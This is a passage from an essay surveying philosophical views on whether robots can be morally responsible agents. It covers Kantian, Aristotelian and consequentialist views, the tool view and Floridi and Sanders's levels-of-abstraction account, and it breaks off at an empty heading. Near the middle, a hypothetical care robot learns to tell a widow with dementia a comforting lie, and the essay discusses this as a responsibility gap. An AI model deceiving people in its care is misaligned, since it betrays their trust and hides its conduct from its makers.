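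Kant then considers a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Such a man deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem", because he is following an inclination that happens to lead him to do the right thing. Kant reserves esteem for someone who is too grief-stricken to feel for others but helps them anyway, because it is his duty. So a lack of sympathy would not count against the robot, but a lack of all feeling might, because Kant describes respect for the moral law as a feeling, although one that reason produces.

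Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), agrees with Kant about the shopkeeper but not about the sympathetic man. In her view, people deserve praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they think of it as a duty. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise if he helps because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. How much praise people deserve depends partly on how deeply they care. Someone who would help only when it was easy deserves less than someone who would also have helped when it was very hard.

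Arpaly does not directly ask which beings can earn praise, as Semler notes, but she does discuss a dog that destroys someone's favourite shoe. The dog is not to blame, because it cannot grasp or even keep track of things like who owns what. This suggests that, to deserve praise or blame, a machine would have to be able to recognise the features that make an act right or wrong.

It is right for the robot to stop because a person is hurt and needs help. We could test whether the robot was responding to that fact by changing the details. If it would have driven past an injured woman lying on the grass beside the path, it was probably responding to an obstacle. If it stops for injured people wherever they are lying, but not for sunbathers or shop dummies, it is at least keeping track of who needs help.

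A fall detector in a nursing home detects when someone needs help, but nobody thinks it cares. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder explain moral concern as wanting what is right or good for its own sake. A robot would need something like that desire as well as the ability to detect need. Kant would add that no test of behaviour could prove that the robot had the right motive, because moral worth depends on "inner principles, which one does not see". He thought the same was true of people, who can be wrong even about their own motives.

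### Smart on the effects of praise and blame

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the freedom Kant wanted made no sense. In "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), he justified holding people responsible by its effects on their behaviour. Suppose Tommy has not done his homework. If he failed because he is stupid, his teacher has no reason to scold him, since scolding will not make him cleverer. If he failed because he is lazy, a threat may well work, so the teacher says that he could have done it and holds him responsible. She can do so while accepting that heredity and environment made him lazy.

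Smart also distinguished blaming from grading. People can grade one another's courage or honesty much as they grade apples, and this is useful because it tells others what to expect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stingy person, who might make a good banker but a bad organiser of parties. Smart thought people should keep grading one another but stop passing judgment in a way that assumes a special kind of freedom.

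The delivery robot is easy to grade, and it should get good marks. Whether it is responsible in Smart's sense depends on how it works. If its program is fixed, thanking it will not change its behavior. If it learns from customer ratings and the pedestrian gives it five stars, her praise will make it more likely to stop next time, and the robot starts to resemble Tommy. But a dog resembles him in the same way, and so does a spam filter that improves when users correct its mistakes.

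A defender of Smart could try to exclude the spam filter by requiring that a responsible agent be able to anticipate what will happen to it. Smart's examples include threats and promises, which work only on something with this ability. Tommy can imagine the punishment and decide that climbing trees is not worth it, but the filter does not anticipate any punishment. The dog would probably still count as responsible, because it can learn to expect a scolding.

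Manuel Vargas proposed a stricter version in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He justifies the whole practice of praise and blame by its tendency to make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Individuals are responsible only if they can do both. This excludes the dog and the spam filter and makes the requirement much more like Arpaly's. So consequentialists do not have to hold everything trainable responsible, although Smart's original account comes close to that.

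The main objection to Smart is that he leaves out desert. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on the utilitarian view, people deserve criticism only in the sense that a faulty machine or a cracked mug does. The view also implies that if someone reacts badly to criticism, it would be better to flatter him, however badly he has behaved. Praise raises a similar problem. Praising the robot in the local newspaper might encourage passers-by to help the next person who falls, even if the robot could learn nothing from it. That benefit would be a good reason to print the story, but not to think that the robot had earned the praise.

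### Darwall on claims and demands

Stephen Darwall makes this objection more general in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If blaming someone would do good, that is a reason to blame them, but not a reason to think they are blameworthy, just as a cash prize for believing something is not evidence that it is true. Darwall credits the point to Strawson, who argued that attitudes such as resentment are responses to how people treat one another, not to whether those attitudes are useful.

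Darwall's own account begins with a man standing on your gouty toes. You might tell him you are in pain and hope he cares enough to move. A bystander could give him the same reason. You might instead demand that he get off your foot, which assumes that you have the authority to demand it and that he is answerable to you if he refuses. Darwall calls the reason this demand gives him *second-personal*, because it depends on a relation between you. He thinks moral obligations consist of demands that people have the authority to make of one another and of themselves.

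To be accountable, a being must be able to recognise such a demand as legitimate and make the same demand of itself. Fearing the consequences of refusing is not enough. A dog can learn to stay off the sofa to avoid a scolding without understanding that anyone has a right to keep it off. This is Darwall's clearest disagreement with Smart, because on Darwall's view a being could respond perfectly to rewards and penalties without being accountable for anything.

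When the pedestrian calls for help, the delivery robot might treat her words simply as evidence that someone nearby is in distress, and that could be enough to make it stop. On Darwall's account, an accountable robot would also have to recognize that she has a claim on it. If it had driven past, it would have to be able to accept her complaint and blame itself, not merely play a recorded apology. It could also acknowledge that the customer waiting for the parcel has a claim, and explain why that claim had to give way to an emergency.

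Darwall also thinks that anyone who must answer to others' demands has the standing to make demands of their own. If teenagers kicked the robot while it waited for the ambulance, it would be entitled to tell them to stop. On his view, accepting a robot as a moral agent would therefore mean accepting some obligations to it.

### Which theories could include robots

Under Smart's theory, some machines already in use could be responsible, because they learn from approval and correction. But responsibility in his sense does not imply desert, so this would not show that the delivery robot deserved praise. Under Vargas's version, robots could also be responsible, but only if they could recognise moral considerations.

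Arpaly's and Darwall's theories need no revision either. Both describe what a responsible agent can do or care about, whatever the agent is made of. They would exclude a robot that merely detected falls, but not one that wanted to help for the woman's sake or recognised her claim on it.

Aristotle's theory could count a robot with its own desires and feelings as a responsible agent, but it would need substantial revision to include a robot without them. A defender of that revision would have to argue that some other trained disposition could play the same role as pleasure, pain and desire, which are central to Aristotle's account of character. The theory would need a smaller revision to include a robot that had feelings but had never had any say in its own training, and it seems to need the same revision to include some people.

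Kant's theory is the hardest to apply to robots. It does not exclude them for not being human, but if responsibility requires freedom from all natural causes, no outside evidence could show that a robot had that freedom. Some later Kantians read him less metaphysically. Christine Korsgaard, for example, treats freedom as something people must assume when they deliberate, because nobody can decide what to do while treating the decision as already made. On her reading, a robot would be subject to the same moral law as a person if it had to decide in this way whether to stop for the pedestrian, rather than just responding mechanically to its camera.

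## The view that robots are tools and only people are responsible

Defenders of the tool view would say that it never makes sense to praise or blame the delivery robot, whichever ethical theory one accepts. If a burglar breaks a shopkeeper's arm with a crowbar, nobody blames the crowbar. Sullins calls this the "user, tool, and victim model". The tool comes between the person who acts and the person who suffers, and the blame belongs to whoever used it, or to its designers if the design was at fault. On this model, if the robot stops for an injured pedestrian, any praise belongs to the engineers who programmed it to stop. If it drives past one, the blame belongs to them, or perhaps to the company that sent it out.

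This view has a lot in its favour. It requires no theory of machine minds, and courts already know how to deal with faulty brakes and careless drivers. It also directs blame at people who can do something about the problem, since a manufacturer that has to answer for its robots' mistakes has a reason to build better robots.

A crude version of the model, which treats tools as morally neutral, is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by how they order results. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls such technologies "active mediators" because they help shape what people perceive and do. But something can influence people without being responsible for that influence, as a speed bump does when it makes drivers slow down.

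### Johnson on what computers lack

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defends a version of the tool view that does not treat computers as neutral. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, consisting of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent's body does something.
3. The mental state causes what the body does.
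4. The bodily event has an effect on the outside world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four conditions. When a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, changes inside the computer cause an outward event that harms someone. But computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if we called some of their internal states "mental", she argues, computers would still not intend to act.

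Johnson explains this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Each believes that a woman named Mary is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her and sees a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. In her view, John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and the difference comes from their freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality and accountability would make no sense without it.

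Some computer scientists and philosophers reply that neural networks can also behave in ways their programming does not fully determine. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the respect that matters. That seems fair, but it supports being unsure, not her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. As Kant pointed out, we cannot observe other people's freedom either. Johnson could reply that other people are made as we are and computers are not. That is some reason to give people the benefit of the doubt, but not to rule out that computers could ever be independent moral agents.

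The rest of Johnson's argument doesn't depend on this mysterious freedom. Designers build a computer to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and users then use it for their own purposes. She says that the computer therefore has a kind of intentionality, which comes from its designers and has no effect until someone uses the computer. So when a person acts with a computer, the designer's intentions, the user's intentions and the way the machine is set to behave all play a part.

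Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was in the field and why it exploded under her weight. If a landslide had killed her, there might have been nobody to criticise. Johnson calls artefacts such as landmines and computers "moral entities". She thinks people should judge how these artefacts are designed and what they do, but that the artefacts are only components of human action and not agents by themselves.

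Brey (2014) similarly calls artefacts with moral implications "moral factors" rather than agents. Unlike Johnson, he allows that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation and so resemble human agents.

### Bryson on responsibility as a design choice

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that societies could treat robots as moral agents but should not. She defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. She thinks no discovery about robots could settle whether they are moral agents, because societies construct both their machines and their ethical systems.

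Bryson's argument relies on a difference between robots and animals. Animals already existed and could suffer, so people had to work out what they owed them. With robots, people choose what to build as well as how to treat it, so they can avoid building machines that could suffer, compete with humans or be owed anything. Bryson thinks giving robots moral standing would have large drawbacks and little benefit for humans or robots. She would hold the owner or operator responsible, or the manufacturer if the robot malfunctions, as with other products.

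Johnson also thinks it would be dangerous to treat computers as independent agents, because that would separate what they do from the people who make and deploy them, and encourage the idea that technology develops by itself and nobody can change its direction.

These may be good reasons not to hold robots responsible, but, as Darwall argued against Smart, the effects of blaming something do not determine whether it deserves blame. Bryson's definition of a moral agent avoids this difficulty, but only for those who accept it.

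Bryson's argument is more persuasive about institutions, where people do have to decide who answers for what. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, she and Chris Schmitz describe "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because nobody can say who holds it. Suppose a benefits office turns down a disabled man's claim, and the official at the desk tells him the system decided. The official did not make the decision, her manager does not understand it, and the supplier says it only provided the software. Schmitz and Bryson argue that such situations result from design choices and are not an inevitable effect of AI. The office could have named an official to answer for each decision and made sure staff could check whether the software was working.

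They also explain why the official has to be human. Accountability can help maintain a society only if those held accountable respond to penalties. Civil servants want promotions and do not want to spend part of their limited lives in prison. It is at least unclear what would motivate a machine in the same way.

Schmitz and Bryson do not think "tool" is quite the right word for AI. A tool usually has a particular purpose, but a few global companies now supply AI systems that can do many kinds of office work. Schmitz and Bryson instead compare AI to a bureaucracy's hierarchy and procedures, which influence every decision without being responsible for any of them. On this comparison, as on the tool view, AI itself does not deserve praise or blame.

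### The Catholic Church on conscience

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, says that human beings, unlike machines, are moral agents. Paragraph 39 describes a moral agent as someone who makes decisions freely and accepts their consequences. It adds that only a human being is self-aware enough to hear and follow the voice of conscience. Pope Francis had earlier said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities by applying criteria or statistics, while human beings can also decide in their hearts.

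Some of the Vatican's reasons are theological. It teaches that each person is a union of body and soul, that God created people in his image, and that free will belongs to the soul. A reader who doesn't believe in souls has little reason to accept this part of the argument. Many secular philosophers agree that a moral agent needs freedom, self-awareness and conscience, but the Vatican would need a further argument to show that no machine could ever have them.

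The note also says that human intelligence grows out of a bodily life. People learn from illness, from being reconciled with someone, even from a sunset, while AI has no body and learns from data. Robots do have bodies, but they don't fall ill or grow up. Christian theologians blamed the fallen angels, who had no bodies, which suggests that a body is not essential for responsibility. This example is consistent with the note, which compares machines only with humans, but it means the lack of a living body cannot be the whole reason machines are not moral agents.

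Pope Leo XIV took the same position in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, denying in paragraph 99 that AI has a moral conscience. If that is right, much depends on the consciences of the people who build it. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (USCCB, 2026), a US bishops' conference report, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged at the encyclical's launch that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers. He said that AI laboratories needed informed critics to tell them when they were failing.

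### Three different claims

People who call robots tools may mean that no current robot is a moral agent, that no robot could ever be one, or that people should not build robots that are moral agents.

The first claim, which is about present machines, is the most modest, and many people who reject the tool view accept it. Sullins, for example, thinks a robot nurse could be a full moral agent, but that nobody yet offers one. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that trustworthy agency requires intentional action and an understanding of the norms that govern one's behaviour, and that people and current AI systems meet such conditions differently. But the claim may not stay true for long, and it gives no reason to think robots are tools by nature.

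Johnson makes the second claim, and the Vatican seems to as well. This claim would hold no matter how much robots improved, so it needs a much stronger argument. Johnson would have to show that no machine could intend to act, and the Vatican would have to show that no machine could have a conscience.

Bryson makes the third claim, that people should not build responsible machines. This would have little point if the second claim were true and such machines could not exist. Even then, people could build machines that only *seem* responsible, and Johnson's worry about losing sight of the people behind them would apply to those too.

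### Whether to build artificial moral agents

The best-known dispute over the third claim concerns machines much less advanced than those Bryson has in mind. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) define these agents as robots that can reason about moral matters, not only safety, without a person directing them at the time. This definition is close to Moor's explicit ethical agent, which need not deserve blame for anything.

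Supporters of moral machines argue that robots will increasingly work in hospitals, homes and war zones, where they could hurt people, and so will need to reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a therapy dog in a care home could hurt people too, but its trainers make sure it is safe and nobody expects it to think about ethics. They also mention Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises the operator, who still makes the decision. People already prevent injuries by putting guards over lawnmower blades and sensors in lift doors, and by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the aim is to prevent injuries, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" may help to sell it, but it misleads users by inviting them to believe that the robot cares about them. They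 propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe several situations in which safety is not enough. A robot that only avoids causing harm will not rescue someone who falls into a river. A robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for all its patients has to decide whose safety comes first. If a care robot's patient refuses to take her pills, the safest course might be to make her take them, but she has a right to refuse.

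Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that a person should make such decisions. Formosa and Ryan accept that this is often best, but there is no time to consult anyone when a self-driving car is about to crash. It is also hard to keep cars out of situations where they might have to choose. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that AlphaGo's unpredictable moves harm nobody, because it only plays Go. Robbins later suggested confining cars to special zones without pedestrians or human drivers, as a dishwasher confines the washing-up to a box. Formosa and Ryan reply that people outside the zones would then have to rely on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another.

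The two sides also disagree about a case in which an elderly woman asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use it to show how hard it is to say what counts as misusing a robot. Formosa and Ryan think a relative would usually bring her the wine, because it is her choice. A robot that could weigh her health against her independence would probably do better than one that follows a fixed rule.

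Formosa and Ryan seem to be right that some machines will face choices that safety alone doesn't settle. They are cautious about where to use such machines, and they share van Wynsberghe and Robbins's worry that people might lose their moral skills if they left too many decisions to robots. But their case weakens the tool view much less than it might appear to. One of their examples is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves towards the smaller group because this maximises happiness. They think engineers could probably build a simple version already, and they would call it a moral agent. A defender of the tool view can say that the engineers made the moral judgment when they wrote the rule, and that anyone who objects to the rule should complain to the engineers.

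Formosa and Ryan also discuss conscious machines with free will, which are nearer to Bryson's concern. They argue that if such machines could suffer, that would be a reason to treat them well, not to avoid making them, just as people have children even though children can suffer. The comparison misses part of Bryson's point, because engineers, unlike parents, can choose to make something that cannot suffer, and such a machine might do the same work.

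### Machines that surprise their makers

The user, tool and victim model works best when the tool does what its user wants. Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. It learns from each attempt which technique works on which kind of machine, and after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns the way its designer programmed it to, and people who release something they do not fully understand are responsible for the risk they take. The Vatican likewise accepts that AI systems sometimes work in ways nobody can reconstruct, but says they still pursue goals humans gave them.

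This is convincing about the worm, whose user wanted to break into computers, but less convincing when the makers meant well and took care. For example, a care robot designed to keep patients calm might learn to tell a widow with dementia that her husband will visit tomorrow. Its makers may have tested it for months without ever thinking it would lie. A defender of the tool view can say that they should have tested it for longer. If no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the defender can say that nobody is to blame, as when a healthy-looking tree falls on a car. Some philosophers find that answer hard to accept, and call such cases responsibility gaps.

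Even when a robot's makers are clearly at fault, that doesn't rule out the robot being at fault too. If a father lends his car to his teenage son, knowing that the boy has been drinking, both of them are to blame for the crash. So even if Johnson shows that designers and users are responsible for the worm, she hasn't shown that only people are responsible for what robots do. For that, she also needs her earlier claim that the program lacks something the son has, such as the ability to form an intention of his own.

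### Praise for a guide dog

Sullins argues that a thing made for human purposes need not be a mere tool, and gives the guide dog as an example. If technology means manipulating nature for human ends, he says, then domestic dogs are a technology, because people have bred them for use for thousands of years. Sullins still praises a guide dog along with its trainer, and if a dog can share praise this way, a robot might share it with its programmers.

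In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) replies that a dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it. Dogs of the same breed tend to behave alike even in very different homes, and a trainer has to work with those tendencies. Engineers, by contrast, create a robot's entire nature. She concludes that a guide dog can share moral responsibility but a robot cannot.

One objection is that a robot that learns from experience develops tendencies that nobody gave it. Balogh answers by citing a passage from *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018), which says that people fully understand a robot's circuits, that human coders wrote its software, and that even learning machines depend on people to set them up and train them. This answer is weaker for systems whose behaviour, as Sifakis puts it, emerges from millions of interacting parameters and not from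 explicit rules, because coders wrote the procedure for training them but not what they learned.

It is also unclear why having a nature that humans did not design should make a dog responsible. A wasp has one too, and nobody thinks a wasp is to blame for stinging. Balogh says robots are exempt because someone designed them with a specific intention. But the Vatican believes that God created human beings intentionally, and still holds them responsible for what they do. Anyone who agrees with the Vatican about this needs a different reason to exempt robots.

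Johnson and Verdicchio give a better reason to distinguish dogs from robots. According to the University of Bergen's summary of their paper, they accept that both can be trained, can help or harm people and can win their affection, but point out that animals feel and suffer while robots do not. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a blog that defends comparing robots to animals, notes that the comparison usually involves pets and working animals, with which people already have relationships. People may admire a guide dog partly for its devotion to its owner, which a robot that felt nothing would lack.

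Defenders of the tool view can also question what praising the dog means. If a guide dog led its owner into traffic, people would ask how it had been trained and whether it should retire, but few would think it deserved blame. In that case, praising the dog does not imply that it could also deserve blame. Formosa and Ryan mention that a dog's owner can be legally and even morally responsible for what it does without fully controlling it. Defenders of the tool view would treat a robot's owner the same way.

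Sullins accepts something close to the tool view for the robots that police forces and armies may soon use. He compares these robots to guard dogs and says that most of the praise or blame for what they do belongs to the people who own and operate them, while defenders of the tool view would say that all of it does.

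## The view that robots can be moral agents without having minds

Floridi and Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that some programs and robots are moral agents because they can do good and evil, even if they have no free will, mental states or responsibility for what they do. They still agree with the tool view that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a piece of software. Two years later, Sullins built on their position but went further, arguing that a robot with no claim to a mind could have duties and rights, and could share the praise or blame for its actions with the people who made it.

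### Levels of abstraction

Both accounts rely on the idea of a level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone uses to describe a system for a given purpose. Suppose Anne, Ben and Carole are talking about a car. Anne might buy it, so she mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner. Ben likes to tinker and has noticed that the engine is not original. Carole, an economist, talks about fuel costs and resale value. All three describe the same car correctly, but at different levels of abstraction.

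Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a level of abstraction in three steps. A *typed variable* is a name with the set of values it can take, such as a colour that can be red, amber or green. It becomes an *observable* when someone states which feature of the world it represents, such as the light showing at a crossroads in Rome. A *level of abstraction* is a finite set of at least one observable. In Oxford the colour would need a fourth value, because the lights there show red and amber together for part of the cycle. An engineer building a traffic light would need a different observable, probably the wavelength of the light.

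The choice of level of abstraction affects how a system seems to behave. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column appears to stay still, and captures seem random, although nothing in the game is random. An observer who could also see the rows could reconstruct the whole game.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

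At a very high level of abstraction, an agent is anything that has an effect on its surroundings. Earthquakes would then be agents, so Floridi and Sanders look for a more detailed level that excludes earthquakes but still includes human beings. They treat anything that changes as a *transition system*, which consists of a set of possible states and the transitions that take the system from one state to another. A system is an agent, at a given level, if it meets three criteria at that level:

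- *Interactivity*: the system and its surroundings can act on each other. Some of its transitions have the form (s, i) → (s′, o), where an input i changes its state from s to s′ and produces an output o.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it. Some of its transitions have the form s → s′, with no input.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rule by which it moves between states. If R is the old rule, experience can replace it with a new rule, R′.

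A delivery robot could be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It is interactive if it brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian, and autonomous if it heads home when its internal clock reaches six. It is adaptive if it takes icy corners more slowly after skidding on a few. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains that an agent with all three properties can learn its own way of operating from experience.

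None of the criteria is very demanding by itself. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, mention that a pendulum counts as autonomous, although it is neither interactive nor adaptive. Whether a system meets a criterion depends on what the observer records. If someone records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself, and the change counts as internal at that level of description.

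### A matchbox machine that learns

Floridi and Sanders show how much depends on the level of abstraction with the example of Menace, a machine Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Menace has one matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it might have to move, and the coloured beads in each box represent the legal moves from that position. To make a move, the operator finds the right box and takes a bead from it at random. After each game, the operator adjusts the boxes that Menace used. If it lost, he removes one bead for each move it made. If it drew, he replaces each of those beads with two, and if it won, with four.

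Suppose a box contains two red beads and two blue ones, so Menace is equally likely to make either move. If it draws a red bead and wins, the box will then contain five red beads and two blue ones, and the chance of red next time will be 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If it draws a red bead and loses, the box will contain one red bead and two blue ones, and the chance of red will fall to a third. After enough games, Menace never loses.

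The table shows how Menace appears at three levels of abstraction.

| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The moves and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

An observer who watches a whole tournament can work out that Menace used to choose red half the time and now chooses it more often. Its rule for choosing moves seems to have changed, so it is adaptive and therefore an agent. An observer who can also look inside the boxes sees that the rule has always been to take a bead at random. Only the number of beads has changed, and at this level the beads are part of Menace's state rather than its rule, so Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

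A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections is an agent to the user, who sees only which messages get through, but not to a programmer who can read the code. Floridi and Sanders think the user's level is the appropriate one for most modern software, because companies rarely let their customers see the code.

### Two carers on a security camera

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two hospital carers, H and W, through a security camera. Both record the patients' condition, decide for themselves how warm to keep the room, and change their methods when a treatment fails. Then H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the film doesn't show which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell them apart should accept both as moral agents.

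One objection is that observing behaviour misses what matters, because a machine might have no goals, beliefs, wishes or freedom. Floridi and Sanders reply that machines can already behave in goal-directed ways, so goals would not help an observer to tell a human from a machine. They add that nobody can directly observe beliefs and wishes, even in other people. They also say a machine is free enough if its behaviour is not fully determined and it could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

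Floridi and Sanders' reply about freedom is the weakest of these. As their own chess example shows, a system can look undetermined just because the observer cannot see enough of it. If that is all the machine's freedom amounts to, it would disappear as soon as someone read the code. The reply about beliefs and wishes is better but incomplete. A jury cannot observe a defendant's intentions either, and it still has to decide whether he killed his wife on purpose. Floridi and Sanders would say that the jury is deciding whether he is responsible for her death, which they treat as a separate question from whether he is a moral agent.

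### How to calculate whether a thermostat is evil

Floridi and Sanders use a *threshold function* to sort moral agents into good and evil ones. The function combines the values of all the observables at a given level into a single value. People agree beforehand on the highest acceptable value, called the tolerance. If f is the function, x(t) stands for the observables at time t, and T is the tolerance, then the agent is morally good if f(x(t)) ≤ T at all times and morally evil if f(x(t)) ever exceeds T.

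One of their examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and can revise its own operating criteria. The threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being the hospital wants for them. Suppose nurses score a patient from 0 to 10 for comfort and for sleep. They want a score of 8 on each and set a tolerance of 3. On Monday the patient scores 7 for comfort and 6 for sleep. The distance from the target is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, which is within the tolerance. On Tuesday the room overheats and the scores fall to 5 and 4. The distance is now √(3² + 4²) = 5, which exceeds the tolerance, so on this view the thermostat is morally evil.

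For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 2 per cent, a filter that makes 18 mistakes in 1,000 messages is good and one that makes 25 is evil. In earlier work, Floridi and Sanders counted a filter's action as bad if it sorted even one message wrongly, which amounts to a tolerance of zero.

If the tolerance is a simple percentage, blocking a job offer counts as no worse than letting through an advertisement for shoes. One could give the job offer more weight, but somebody would have to decide how much. Floridi and Sanders accept that people have to use ethical judgement to set the tolerance, and that thresholds for human conduct are usually only partly numerical. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), notes that their definition of moral agency applies regardless of who decides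 what is good or evil. A defender of the tool view could therefore say, as with the car that counts pedestrians, that people made the moral judgement, in this case the nurses.

### Accountability without responsibility

According to Floridi and Sanders, calling a thermostat evil is not the same as blaming it. They call an agent *accountable* for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source. The agent is also *responsible* for it, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. Their sense of "accountable" is much weaker than Watson's or Shoemaker's, in which other people can fairly sanction an accountable agent or be angry at it.

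Floridi and Sanders argue that much moral assessment has nothing to do with responsibility. They call the opposite assumption a "juridical fallacy", because it treats a moral agent as something one could put on trial. Oedipus, for example, did his best to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, and did both anyway. On their view he is accountable for these evils, because he was their source, but he isn't responsible for them. Similarly, a rescue dog that finds a missing walker does something good, although to the dog the search is a game. Parents also tell a toddler that it was wrong to bite her brother, long before she is old enough to deserve blame.

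They also have a practical reason for separating accountability from responsibility. It is often hard to find a person to blame for what software does. Large teams build it out of components that other people wrote, managers change the requirements, and some programs write other programs. If accountability does not depend on responsibility, people can identify a program as the source of a harm and do something about it without first finding someone to blame.

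Societies censure human wrongdoers by disapproving of them, isolating them or, in some places, executing them. Floridi and Sanders propose three corresponding measures for machines:

1. Engineers monitor the machine and modify it.
2. They move it to a part of the network with no connection to the rest.
3. They delete it without keeping a backup.

Anti-virus programs already do something similar when they offer to repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. Floridi and Sanders suggest that agencies may one day have to police artificial agents, as police forces now police people. They also went through the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics and found that nearly all of its sixteen rules of ethical behaviour would make sense for machines. The main exception was the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and they were not sure it was reasonable to expect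 that of human engineers either.

Floridi and Sanders compare these measures to building higher banks along a river that floods. The measures are not punishment, and they are closer to what Smart called grading than to blame.

### Sullins's care robot

Sullins expects more of a moral agent than the ability to cause good or evil. He proposes three questions to ask about a robot, at a reasonable level of abstraction, and counts it as a moral agent if the answer to each is yes:

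1. Is the robot significantly autonomous? It must not be under the direct control of its programmers, its users or anyone else. The better it is at achieving its goals in this condition, the more agency it has.
2. Is its behaviour intentional? It is enough if the behaviour is so complex that people can explain it only by ascribing to the robot a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. Is it in a position of responsibility? It is if people can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

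Sullins gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Suppose it notices that a patient, Mr Hughes, has stopped finishing his meals. It tries smaller portions and asks whether his teeth hurt. When he loses weight, it tells the doctor, and when his son asks it to stop making a fuss, it politely refuses. The robot passes the first test because nobody is steering it. It seems to pass the second because it would be hard to explain what it did without saying that it was trying to help Mr Hughes. It passes the third because its refusal to obey the son makes sense only if it has a duty to Mr Hughes. A human nurse who did all this would be a moral agent, and Sullins thinks a machine that carries out a nurse's duties in this way would be one too.

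Sullins says that the robot doesn't have to actually believe it has a duty to Mr Hughes. Its beliefs can be "merely apparent", as long as they guide what it does when it faces a moral problem. One reason he gives is that nobody can prove that other people have intentions in the strongest sense either.

Sullins takes a similar line on free will. Selmer Bringsjord, who thinks that no robot could be a moral agent, programmed a robot called PERI to hold a globe, which represented a good act, or to drop it, which represented a bad one. PERI's program determined which it did. Bringsjord could have made PERI surprise him by adding a random factor, but then chance would have determined the act, not PERI. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so if this argument showed that PERI isn't a moral agent, it would show the same about people. This is a reasonable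 challenge, but it doesn't show that PERI and a person are alike. Bringsjord could try to answer it by explaining what people can do with their upbringing that PERI cannot do with its program.

The third requirement concerns responsibility *to* someone, as a nurse has responsibilities to her patients, whereas deserving blame means being responsible *for* something. One could accept that the care robot behaves as if it had duties and still doubt that it would deserve blame for neglecting them. Sullins does not separate the two as sharply as Floridi and Sanders do. He thinks robots that meet all three requirements would have rights as well as responsibilities, whether or not they were persons. Less capable robots would still deserve some moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy them but would not have to treat them as equals.

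Sullins wrote that a care robot of this kind was not "currently on offer", although he thought even the modest robots of the time were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected that this account needlessly complicated deciding who was responsible when a robot did something immoral. In a later version of the paper, Sullins replied that it would be some time before people met a machine that was their moral equal, but that they should watch how machines developed and grant that status to any machine as soon as it deserved it. He also warned against using less capable machines as if they were full moral agents.

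### Whether the choice of level settles the answer

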